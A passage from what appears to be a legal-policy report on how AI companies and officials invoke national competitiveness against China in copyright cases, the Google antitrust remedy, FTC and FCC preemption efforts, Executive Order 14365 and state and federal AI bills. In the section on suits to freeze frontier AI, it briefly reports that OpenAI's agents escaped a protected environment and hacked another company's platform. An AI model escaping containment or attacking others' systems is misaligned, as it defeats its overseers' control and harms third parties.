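The trade groups were right about the settlement, the lack of an appeal and the prospect of more suits. In December 2025 a group of writers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others separately because they wanted more than $3,000 a work. The trade groups were wrong about investment, at least in Anthropic's case, but the settlement had removed the threat of a far larger judgment, so the case doesn't show how investors would have reacted to one. The payment was also for pirating books, and Alsup's ruling that Anthropic could train on them without a license still stood.

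### Ross, the Justice Department and the open cases

In 2020, Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used material derived from Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw, to build a rival AI search tool. Ross shut down in early 2021, saying the lawsuit had drained its money and kept it from raising more. The shutdown is better evidence than anything in *Bartz* that copyright suits can deter investors, and it limits Chhabria's point about companies finding a way to pay. It is weak evidence of harm to the country, since other companies went on to sell AI tools for legal research.

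The case continued without the business, and in September 2026 the competitiveness argument reached it indirectly. The Justice Department had filed a statement of interest in the combined copyright cases against OpenAI in New York, arguing that training on copyrighted works is fair use. It cited a "strong interest" in a competitive AI industry and the importance of AI to national security (quoted in ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). The department also argued that compulsory payment would put American companies "at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*).

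Ross pointed the Third Circuit, the appeals court hearing its case, to the Justice Department's statement, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports. Ross still lost on September 29, in the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The judges considered it an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. The loss is weak evidence that such statements don't help AI developers, because Ross had trained a direct competitor to the product it copied from, which is about the worst position for a fair-use defense. Rightsholders still expect the ruling to hurt generative AI companies, as Madigan (2026) argues for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

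The strength of the department's argument about competitive disadvantage depends on the asymmetry premise, which has some merit. American copyright law generally doesn't reach copying done entirely abroad, so a Chinese developer could train in China without an American license and then compete with companies that had paid for one. The European Union has tried to close the same gap. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) cites a recital in the EU's AI Act under which anyone who sells a general-purpose model in Europe should respect European copyright rules, wherever the model was trained. Recitals guide how courts read a law but are not binding by themselves. Still, the approach suggests that a country worried about unequal burdens could put the same burden on foreign sellers instead of lifting it from its own companies.

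Judge Sidney Stein may have to weigh these arguments in the OpenAI cases. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties, including the New York Times and the Authors Guild, asked him in September to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and that he accepted 56 amicus briefs on November 6. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which both warned of national harm in *Bartz*, support OpenAI. OpenAI published excerpts from 20 of the filings, including the government's, but left out those that favored the publishers, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

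Anthropic's disputes with music publishers are also unsettled. At an October hearing, a judge called the company's fair-use arguments "slippery" (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). In November, a judge dismissed claims over the lyrics of more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to try again (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

### Google's search monopoly

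In antitrust cases the competitiveness argument tends to come up after the defendant has lost, when the judge has to choose a remedy. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, stop the payments and share data with rivals. Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, warned that the proposal would damage America's technological leadership and chill the company's investment in AI. Shortly before the trial on remedies in April 2025, Google added that the country was in a race with China. (In *FTC v. Qualcomm*, an earlier case about chips, the government itself had made a similar plea on a defendant's behalf.)

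On September 2, 2025, Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome. He let Google keep paying for default placement because he feared that a ban would badly hurt phone makers and browser companies that depend on the money. But he forbade exclusive contracts and ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and some data on how people use the search engine.

Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. He was reluctant to intervene heavily because investors were putting large sums into companies such as OpenAI, which he thought better placed to challenge Google than any search company had been in decades. But he also extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini app, so that Google could not use the same tactics to dominate AI assistants. Both points concern competition among American firms, and neither supports Walker's claim about the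 country's leadership. Someone worried about China could even welcome a remedy that helps OpenAI catch up with Google.

Mehta's order also bars companies that pose a risk to US national security from receiving Google's data. The government can thus keep the data from a company tied to Beijing while American rivals still get it.

Google appealed in January 2026, and the government then appealed too. Because Mehta refused the harshest measures, Google's later success in AI is weak evidence of what a forced sale of Chrome would have done. Tech Policy Press' *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) found similarly cautious reasoning in Meta's victory over the Federal Trade Commission two months after his ruling, and reported worries that technology now changes too fast for antitrust cases to keep up.

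### The suits over slowing and stopping AI

Two suits filed in late 2026 concern the pace of AI development itself. In the first, the competitiveness argument would help the plaintiffs.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California, the Associated Press reported (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers claim that the companies formed an illegal agreement that will make paid subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for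 regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The subscribers must prove an actual agreement, and several executives praising the same essay may not amount to one. If they do, the companies will have trouble defending the agreement on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was good for the public, because Congress had already decided that it was. The same rule would probably keep the subscribers from winning by arguing that a slowdown helps China. That argument belongs in Congress and the agencies, where the companies have sought an exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

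The second suit seeks far more. On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new frontier models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court halt business practices that violate other laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they challenge include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports the nonprofits' argument that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment and hacked another company's platform.

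No defendant had responded to the November suit by the day after the nonprofits filed it, and no defense filing in either case is known to invoke national competitiveness. It would be surprising if the defendants in the second case never made that argument. A freeze would apply to five American companies and no Chinese ones, so each month of it could shorten the American lead by up to a month. The cost and asymmetry premises are much easier to support here than in a dispute over a disclosure form. The authority premise is too, since the judge could properly consider the consequences when deciding on an injunction.

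The nonprofits would answer by pointing to the stakes, and they have collected the defendants' own statements about them. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's share-offering documents, in which the company warned that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

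### What a prediction of ruin is worth

Anthropic's warning to investors and the trade groups' warning to the Ninth Circuit are both predictions of disaster, but Anthropic and the trade groups had different incentives. A company gains nothing in court by having admitted that its product might be catastrophic, and judges generally give more credit to statements that hurt the person who makes them. Anthropic's warning still needs some discounting, because companies tend to list every imaginable risk in a share offering to avoid being sued by investors over one they left out.

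A warning that helps the speaker is weaker evidence, because the speaker would probably make it whether or not it was true. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a judge thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a ruling would ruin a company. Suppose companies predict ruin 95 percent of the time when it is coming and 80 percent of the time when it isn't. After hearing the prediction, the judge should raise the estimate only to about 12 percent. If sworn testimony and cross-examination cut the rate of false alarms to 20 percent, the judge should raise it to about 35 percent.

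Copyright owners have raised false alarms too. In 1982 Jack Valenti, the film studios' chief lobbyist, told Congress that the video recorder threatened to ruin one of the few American industries with a trade surplus, and compared the machine to the Boston Strangler. The Supreme Court narrowly ruled in 1984 that Sony could keep selling its recorders. By the end of the decade the studios were earning more from home video than from American cinemas. Valenti knew the film business well, but he had assumed it would not adapt.

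To test a company's prediction that a lawsuit will harm investment, a court would first need a specific claim. "This will chill investment" sets no date by which it could be proved wrong, but "a judgment above $20 billion would force us to cancel our next model" can be checked against budgets and loan agreements. The court would also need the company's internal forecasts, which did more to settle the matter in *Kadrey* than any amicus brief could have. It could compare those forecasts with what the company tells investors, since a business that expects a lawsuit to destroy it has to disclose this before selling shares. The court would also need evidence about foreign developers, and federal rules allow the judge to appoint an independent expert to provide it.

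In the Google case, Judge Mehta complained that the parties were asking him to gaze into a crystal ball, which he called not exactly a judge's forte. Judges can reduce the harm their mistakes cause by suspending an order during an appeal, requiring a defendant to pay rather than stop, or starting with a mild remedy and keeping the power to change it. A defendant who claims that every one of these options would be ruinous should have to explain why.

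## Agency proceedings and the comments filed in them

Federal agencies can consider national competitiveness more openly than judges can, and sometimes they have to. But the laws that mention competitiveness mostly apply to rules an agency is writing itself. These laws help a company that wants to stop a new federal safeguard, whereas since 2025 AI companies have mainly asked the federal government to get rid of state safeguards.

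### Laws that mention competitiveness

The clearest wording on competitiveness is in the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires agencies to report new rules to Congress. A rule is "major" under the Act (5 U.S.C. 804) if White House reviewers find that it will probably affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, raise costs or prices sharply, or significantly harm, among other things, innovation or the ability of US-based companies "to compete with foreign-based enterprises". A major rule generally has to wait 60 days before taking effect, and Congress's auditors report on it. Courts may not review the finding that a rule is or isn't major, and the Act does not require an agency to drop a rule because it hurts exporters. Congress can vote to cancel any rule, major or not.

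Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, requires agencies to estimate the costs of their most expensive rules, including any harm to productivity, employment and competitiveness, and compare them with the benefits. White House reviewers can send back a weak analysis. Independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did not have to submit rules for this review until President Trump extended it to them in February 2025. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 also requires some agencies to estimate a costly rule's effect on "international competitiveness", but only if they think an accurate estimate is feasible.

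The weight an agency can give a competitiveness argument depends most on the statute that gives the agency its power. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency may not consider costs when it sets national air-quality standards, so it cannot weigh a commenter's warning about foreign competition. Securities law requires regulators to consider competition and capital formation, which helped business groups defeat a rule in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011). Export-control law treats American technological leadership as part of national security.

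The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 lists continued US leadership in AI research among its purposes, but it mainly coordinates federal research and gives no agency the power to regulate developers. The FTC can weigh a practice's benefits "to consumers or to competition" when it decides whether the practice is unfair. "Competition" here means competition between sellers, so helping the US compete with China doesn't make a practice fair.

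### Why an agency needs Congress to preempt

The FCC tried to override states' methods for calculating depreciation on telephone equipment because it thought those methods would frustrate federal policy. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled for the states, holding that an agency "literally has no power to act", let alone preempt a valid state law, until Congress gives it that power. Two years later, in *City of New York v. FCC*, the Court let the FCC displace stricter local standards for cable television signal quality because Congress had put the agency in charge of such standards.

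The authority premise therefore requires that an agency seeking to preempt a state law be allowed to consider competitiveness and have power over the law's subject. Without that power, the agency can't preempt the law, however good its argument about China is.

### What OpenAI and Google requested

In early 2025 the White House science office asked the public what should go into a national AI plan and received more than 10,000 comments. In its March comment, OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government on testing and security in return for relief from state legislation. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had already introduced that year.

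OpenAI's count of bills is real data, but it doesn't measure the burden on developers, because most bills never become law. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that states adopted around 100 AI measures in 2025, and many such measures cover subjects such as deepfakes or the government's own use of AI, which require little of a frontier developer. OpenAI needed to show how much of its engineers' time the enacted laws would take.

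Unlike most users of the competitiveness argument, OpenAI addressed the asymmetry premise. It listed "regulatory arbitrage" among China's advantages, arguing that state laws would burden American companies more than Chinese ones. It also cited the progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. That example makes protecting the lead seem urgent, but it also raises a problem for OpenAI's request, because DeepSeek narrowed the gap while American developers faced almost no binding safeguards. Something other than regulation must have allowed it to do so.

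Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models and for limits on mandatory disclosure. It argued that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks and too little to the effects of bad regulation on innovation and national competitiveness. It also argued that some disclosures could show adversaries how to defeat a model's protections. The disclosure argument is stronger because it is specific about how a rule could do harm, and a legislature could prevent that harm by letting companies send sensitive details to the government in confidence. Google asserted that differing state laws would slow development but did not estimate by how much.

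### From the request to the AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, three weeks after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on enforcing state AI laws. The plan includes only a weaker form of the preemption that the companies had requested. It says Washington should not send AI-related funding to states with "burdensome" AI regulations, but also should not interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws. It recommends that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary money, and that the FCC evaluate whether state AI laws interfere with its duties.

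Five months later, Executive Order 14365 turned the recommendation about funding into an instruction. It directed the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband money. It also directed other agencies to consider requiring states to sign binding agreements not to enforce such laws while they receive a grant. The recommendation to the FCC became an order to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard that would preempt state ones.

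The sequence of events doesn't prove that OpenAI and Google wrote federal policy. In January 2025, before either company commented, the administration had already promised to remove barriers to American AI leadership, and the science office never had to explain which comments it accepted. Both companies also asked the government to protect training on copyrighted material, but the plan did not mention copyright. Trump wrote in the December order that a national framework should ensure that "copyrights are respected", although the Justice Department later took OpenAI's side in court.

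The order takes up OpenAI's request for relief from state law but not the system of voluntary testing that OpenAI offered with it. The closest provision is the disclosure standard, which the FCC might decide not to adopt.

### The reasoning of Executive Order 14365

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), the order Trump signed on December 11, 2025, begins by describing a race for supremacy against unnamed "adversaries". Trump argues that to win it, American AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation, and that the states are preventing this. He says that fifty different regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. He also says that state laws increasingly require companies to put ideological bias into their models, and suggests that Colorado's ban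 on algorithmic discrimination may force models to produce false results. He concludes that Congress should adopt a single "minimally burdensome" standard that overrides conflicting state laws, and that until it does, his administration must act against the worst state laws.

Only the complaint about fifty regimes directly supports the cost premise. It is strongest for start-ups, since a $200,000 legal bill is a tenth of annual revenue for a company that takes in $2 million but negligible for one that takes in $10 billion. But the laws aimed at the most dangerous models tend to spare small companies. California's SB 53, for example, puts most of its duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

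The order contains no estimate of what state laws cost and no comparison with the rules Chinese companies face. Trump credits his administration's deregulation with trillions of dollars of investment in the United States. Investors committed that money while states were passing the laws he objects to. The figure counts against the claim that state regulation is already thwarting American leadership, although investors might have committed even more without those laws.

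Trump also barred his advisers' proposal to Congress from seeking to preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers (apart from general permitting reforms) or the state's own AI purchases. Child-safety laws can differ from state to state as much as any others, and a chatbot company has to obey all of them. So the administration accepts a patchwork when it thinks the laws prevent enough harm, and the states could reasonably ask why laws on discrimination or catastrophic accidents don't deserve the same treatment.

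### The Commerce list and the broadband money

A president cannot preempt state law just by announcing a policy, so Trump told agencies to act. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of onerous state laws, and gave its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) the same deadline to issue a notice denying some broadband money to the states on that list.

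Commerce had almost certainly not published the list by June 2026, and there is no sign that it has done so since. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, wrote that month that Commerce had published neither the list nor the funding notice, and that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* (2026) instead gives March 11 as the list's publication date and names laws from Colorado and California. The wiki also dates the FTC's policy statement to March 11, but the FTC did not propose one until July. The wiki's editors may have mistaken the deadline for the publication date.

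The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, which Congress created in 2021 with about $42 billion. About $21 billion remained after the first round of state plans, an average of $375 million for each of the 56 states and territories. The order targets the "non-deployment" money, which states could use for purposes other than building networks, such as teaching digital skills.

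Congress can attach conditions to grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold some highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Congress had stated that condition clearly, and it was related to road safety. The broadband statute has no condition about AI. Trump's order requires NTIA to describe how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband projects, presumably to show that the two are related, but NTIA can't state a condition on Congress's behalf. The order limits the penalty to what federal law allows, and federal law may not allow any penalty.

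Officials have avoided saying whether they will make the money depend on states' AI laws. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick deferred answering when the chairman asked about this at a Senate hearing in February, according to the Free State Foundation (2026). On March 6, NTIA (2026) postponed its guidance, saying it needed to review remarks from 175 speakers and 188 written comments. The agency did not mention AI laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding, State AI* (2026) noted that the delayed guidance also covered which states might be ineligible.

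NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee on June 30 that there was "no final decision" on the notice (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). Representative Doris Matsui of California replied that Congress had not made broadband money depend on whether a state regulates AI. In September the agency opened a new round of grants for homes and businesses that still had no service, and left other uses to later guidance (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). Neenan reported the next day that this guidance was not coming soon (*More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). At the end of the month six senators, two of them Republicans, were still pressing for it (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

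A threat can work even if no one carries it out, since a governor who wants the money might veto an AI bill just in case. Some governors may have done so, but states overall were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026).

The penalty could also work against its goal of making the country more competitive, if competitiveness means output per hour. Developers would save some compliance costs when a state gave up its AI law, but a state that kept its law would lose money for digital skills, public-safety communications or farm technology, all of which might make its people more productive.

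### The FCC's missing deadline

The order gave the FCC 90 days to start its proceeding on a disclosure standard, but that period begins only when Commerce publishes its list.

The FCC, however, had already raised the subject in September 2025, when it opened an inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks and asked whether state AI laws were among them. The relevant provision of the Communications Act lets it preempt state requirements that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service, or have that effect. A trade group for phone companies would do best to offer an example, such as a carrier that uses AI to find network faults and has to switch the system off in one state because of a law on automated decisions. This would be a reasonable complaint, and the FCC could address it by preempting that law as it applies to carriers. The same provision would not obviously help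 OpenAI, which sells access to models and does not run a telephone network.

More than twenty state attorneys general from both parties asked the FCC not to preempt state AI laws, mainly because Congress had not given it power over AI. A 2016 federal appeals court ruling, described in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation*, supports their position. The court overturned the FCC's attempt to preempt North Carolina and Tennessee laws that restricted city-owned broadband networks. If the FCC could not override state laws about broadband, which is close to the center of its work, it will have a hard time overriding state laws about language models.

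### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC was also supposed to act by March 11. In April a spokesman promised a statement "very soon", according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The agency proposed one on July 1 and took comments until July 31. No final version is known to have followed.

Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. The FTC reasons that people generally use AI to get accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal may be deceiving them, even if it does so to obey a state law. FTC (2026) argued that federal law implicitly preempts such a state law to the extent that the two conflict. It used Colorado's AI act as its example, although the state had replaced the act in May.

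Suppose a lender uses a model to predict which applicants will repay. The developer finds that the model rejects far more Black applicants than white ones and adjusts it to reduce the gap, because a state law requires reasonable care against discrimination. On the FTC's theory, the lender expected the most accurate prediction and got something else without knowing it. If the adjustment does make the model less accurate and the developer hides this, the lender has a fair complaint.

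But the developer could tell the lender about the adjustment. The FTC objects to "undisclosed objectives", in the words of Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026). A developer that discloses its adjustment can usually obey both the state and the FTC, so there is little conflict for preemption to resolve. The adjustment might also make the model more accurate, if the gap came from flawed data about Black borrowers.

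The proposal's legal form is another weakness. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that the proposal is guidance rather than a rule. The Food and Drug Administration once asserted, in the introduction to a regulation, that its approval of a drug label preempted state lawsuits over the label's warnings. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave that assertion no weight, partly because the agency had never given the states a chance to comment on it. The FTC did invite comments, but the Court decides for itself whether state and federal law conflict, and an agency's opinion can only help persuade it.

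Competitiveness has little bearing on whether a practice deceives consumers, which depends on what they would reasonably believe and whether the practice affects their choices. An American company that misleads its customers can't defend itself by citing competition from China.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2026), asked the FTC to abandon the proposal. It argued that the agency had not shown how obeying a state law deceives anyone and had no power to preempt state laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) made the same objection about preemption in a joint comment with other groups. EFF (2026) also warned that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC judge which AI answers are accurate enough, and would let officials informally pressure developers.

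### The comments side by side

| Commenter and agency | Request | Premises | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, White House | Relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation | Relies on cost, asymmetry, durability and stakes | A count of bills; DeepSeek as an example |
| Google, White House | Preemption for frontier models; narrower disclosure duties | Relies on cost and stakes | A plausible account of how disclosure could do harm; assertion about state laws |
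| State attorneys general, FCC | Leave state AI laws in force | Disputes authority | Legal argument |
| EPIC, FTC | Abandon the proposed statement | Disputes authority | Legal argument |
| EFF and partners, FTC | Withdraw the proposed statement | Disputes authority | Legal argument, mostly constitutional |

Politicians have also filed competitiveness arguments. In February, two House members warned the Commerce Department in a letter from the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans that the United States risked ceding "global AI dominance to the Chinese Communist Party". The letter was about a list meant to identify particular laws, so an example of a law that had delayed a particular product would have been the most useful thing to include.

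The companies and their critics mostly argued about different questions. OpenAI and Google told the White House that state laws would damage the country, while the attorneys general and nonprofits told the agencies that they had no power to act against those laws. The critics' choice makes sense, since winning on authority alone is enough to stop an agency. But neither side gave the government much evidence about how far state laws slow American developers, or whether Chinese developers face fewer obstacles. If Congress passed a statute preempting state AI laws, nearly all of the critics' objections about agency power would become irrelevant, and the companies' claims about cost and China would still be untested.

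## Lobbying in Congress, the states and the European Union

In 2025, Congress came close to blocking the enforcement of state AI laws. In May, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing them into a large tax and spending bill, which the House passed by one vote. In Congress, nobody could answer the argument about China by disputing the authority premise.

### The ten-year moratorium

Republicans planned to pass the bill through budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids a Senate filibuster but allows only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. An outright ban on state laws would probably have broken that rule. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a funding condition under which states could share $500 million for AI infrastructure if they stopped enforcing their AI restrictions for ten years.

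The Senate Commerce Committee's fact sheet *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* argues that the country that leads in AI will shape the century's global order, that conflicting state laws get in developers' way, and that America is therefore at serious risk of losing its dominance to China unless Congress acts soon. The fact sheet does not estimate how much state laws slow developers down or describe the rules in China.

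The remedy is also poorly suited to the argument. The committee stressed that the pause was voluntary, since a state could decline the money and keep its laws. An equal share of $500 million is about $10 million per state. California, where a pause would have mattered most to the leading developers, could easily have done without that amount. Opponents such as Senator Maria Cantwell thought the condition was much less voluntary, because they read it as also putting states' existing broadband grants at risk.

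Opposition to the ten-year moratorium was unusually broad. It came from 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups, unions and conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who shares the worry about China, called the moratorium too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard. Most of these opponents objected that Congress would suspend the states' protections without replacing them, and did not deny that there was an AI race.

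Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz and then abandoned it. She proposed removing the moratorium altogether, and on July 1 the Senate agreed by 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis opposed.

The tally exaggerates how unpopular the idea was, since even Cruz voted for removal after the deal collapsed. But Republicans held 53 seats and could not find 50 votes for it, despite industry lobbying. Minkin (2025), writing for the campaign-reform group Issue One, reported that eight of the largest technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, a total that covers every subject they lobbied on.

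House leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, where a national security argument seems to fit better. They gave up in early December, and Executive Order 14365 followed within days. In 2026 the White House published a policy framework urging Congress to preempt state laws, and Blackburn released her own bill, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

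### Two vetoes

Governors had already heard the competitiveness argument and sometimes acted on it. California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. In August 2024, OpenAI told the bill's sponsor that the bill could drive engineers out of California and that federal rules would do more for America's position against China. Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

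Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not they were used for something risky. Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models but imposes lighter duties. The weight of the duties probably mattered more to him than he admitted in the message.

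Virginia's legislature passed a bill much like Colorado's original law, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. He argued that Virginia would lose jobs and investment and that the bill would burden start-ups without compliance departments most. Colorado's leaders gave similar reasons for rewriting their law.

These governors were mainly protecting their states' position rather than the country's. Their fear that companies would leave is more realistic in one way, because moving from San Francisco to Austin is far easier than moving to Shenzhen. But moving would often not exempt a company from the law. SB 1047 would have covered developers that did business in California wherever they were based, so a company could have escaped it only by giving up Californian customers.

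### Whether federal pressure slowed the states

By the spring of 2026 states had debated thousands of AI bills and enacted hundreds, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Most of the enacted laws, such as those that create study committees or set guidelines for schools, put no duties on AI companies. The number of enacted laws is therefore a poor measure of the burden on developers, as is OpenAI's count of bills.

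Federal pressure stopped some bills. MultiState found that Virginia's lawmakers held back in 2026 because they feared losing broadband money. The White House also directly pressured Republicans in Florida and Utah. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer quoted in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026), said the administration had played a role in killing bills in both states.

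Elsewhere the pressure had little visible effect. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June. In Illinois, members of both parties voted almost unanimously for a bill to make large developers hire independent auditors to check whether they follow their own safety policies. The bill went further than the California and New York laws it was modeled on.

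A rising number of bills doesn't prove that the pressure failed, since there might have been more without it. Lawmakers had also moved to narrower bills, although earlier vetoes are at least part of the reason. For the cost premise, which states held back matters more than how many did. A frontier developer that already has to satisfy California and New York saves little when Utah drops a similar bill. An audit requirement in Illinois is a new cost, and lawmakers there did not yield to the pressure.

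### Accepting the race and writing rules anyway

Some members of Congress accept that the United States must stay ahead in AI and conclude that it needs federal safeguards. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. Obernolte said the draft would keep the country in the lead, and Trahan said it would let the United States set the global standard without smothering innovation.

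The draft offered developers relief from state law in exchange for federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) sets out the terms:

- States could not enforce laws specifically about the development of AI models for three years. They could still regulate how people use and deploy AI.
- Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage.
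- They would also have to explain how they protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), respond to serious incidents and handle risks from models they use internally.
- Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

Large developers would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

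The laws the draft would displace include California's AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI had failed to block in court three months earlier. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. If the federal duties were as strict as the state ones, developers would avoid the cost of complying with several sets of rules, and the public would lose little protection. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is strongest in this form, because it is directed at duplication rather than at the safeguards themselves.

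Safety groups rejected the draft's trade of new federal duties for preemption of state law. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the minimum that states now require into a maximum while the technology was changing fast. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought the duties were too weak to justify preemption. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats also objected, and ABC News described withering criticism from important members of both parties.

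Carson's objection is serious, though the three-year limit partly addresses it, since states would regain their power automatically unless Congress renewed the ban. But three years is a long time in AI, and a state legislature that discovered a new danger in the first year would have to wait or persuade Congress to act.

On July 23 Obernolte introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan, Representative Scott Franklin and three other cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. It would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size. The sponsors again promised to avoid a patchwork and keep the United States the "global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules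 for advanced AI*, 2026).

House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A common audit standard might well help American companies sell abroad, but the sponsors' claim about leadership needs evidence as much as Cruz's did, because sponsors could promise that almost any bill would help America "lead."

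### What the industry spent

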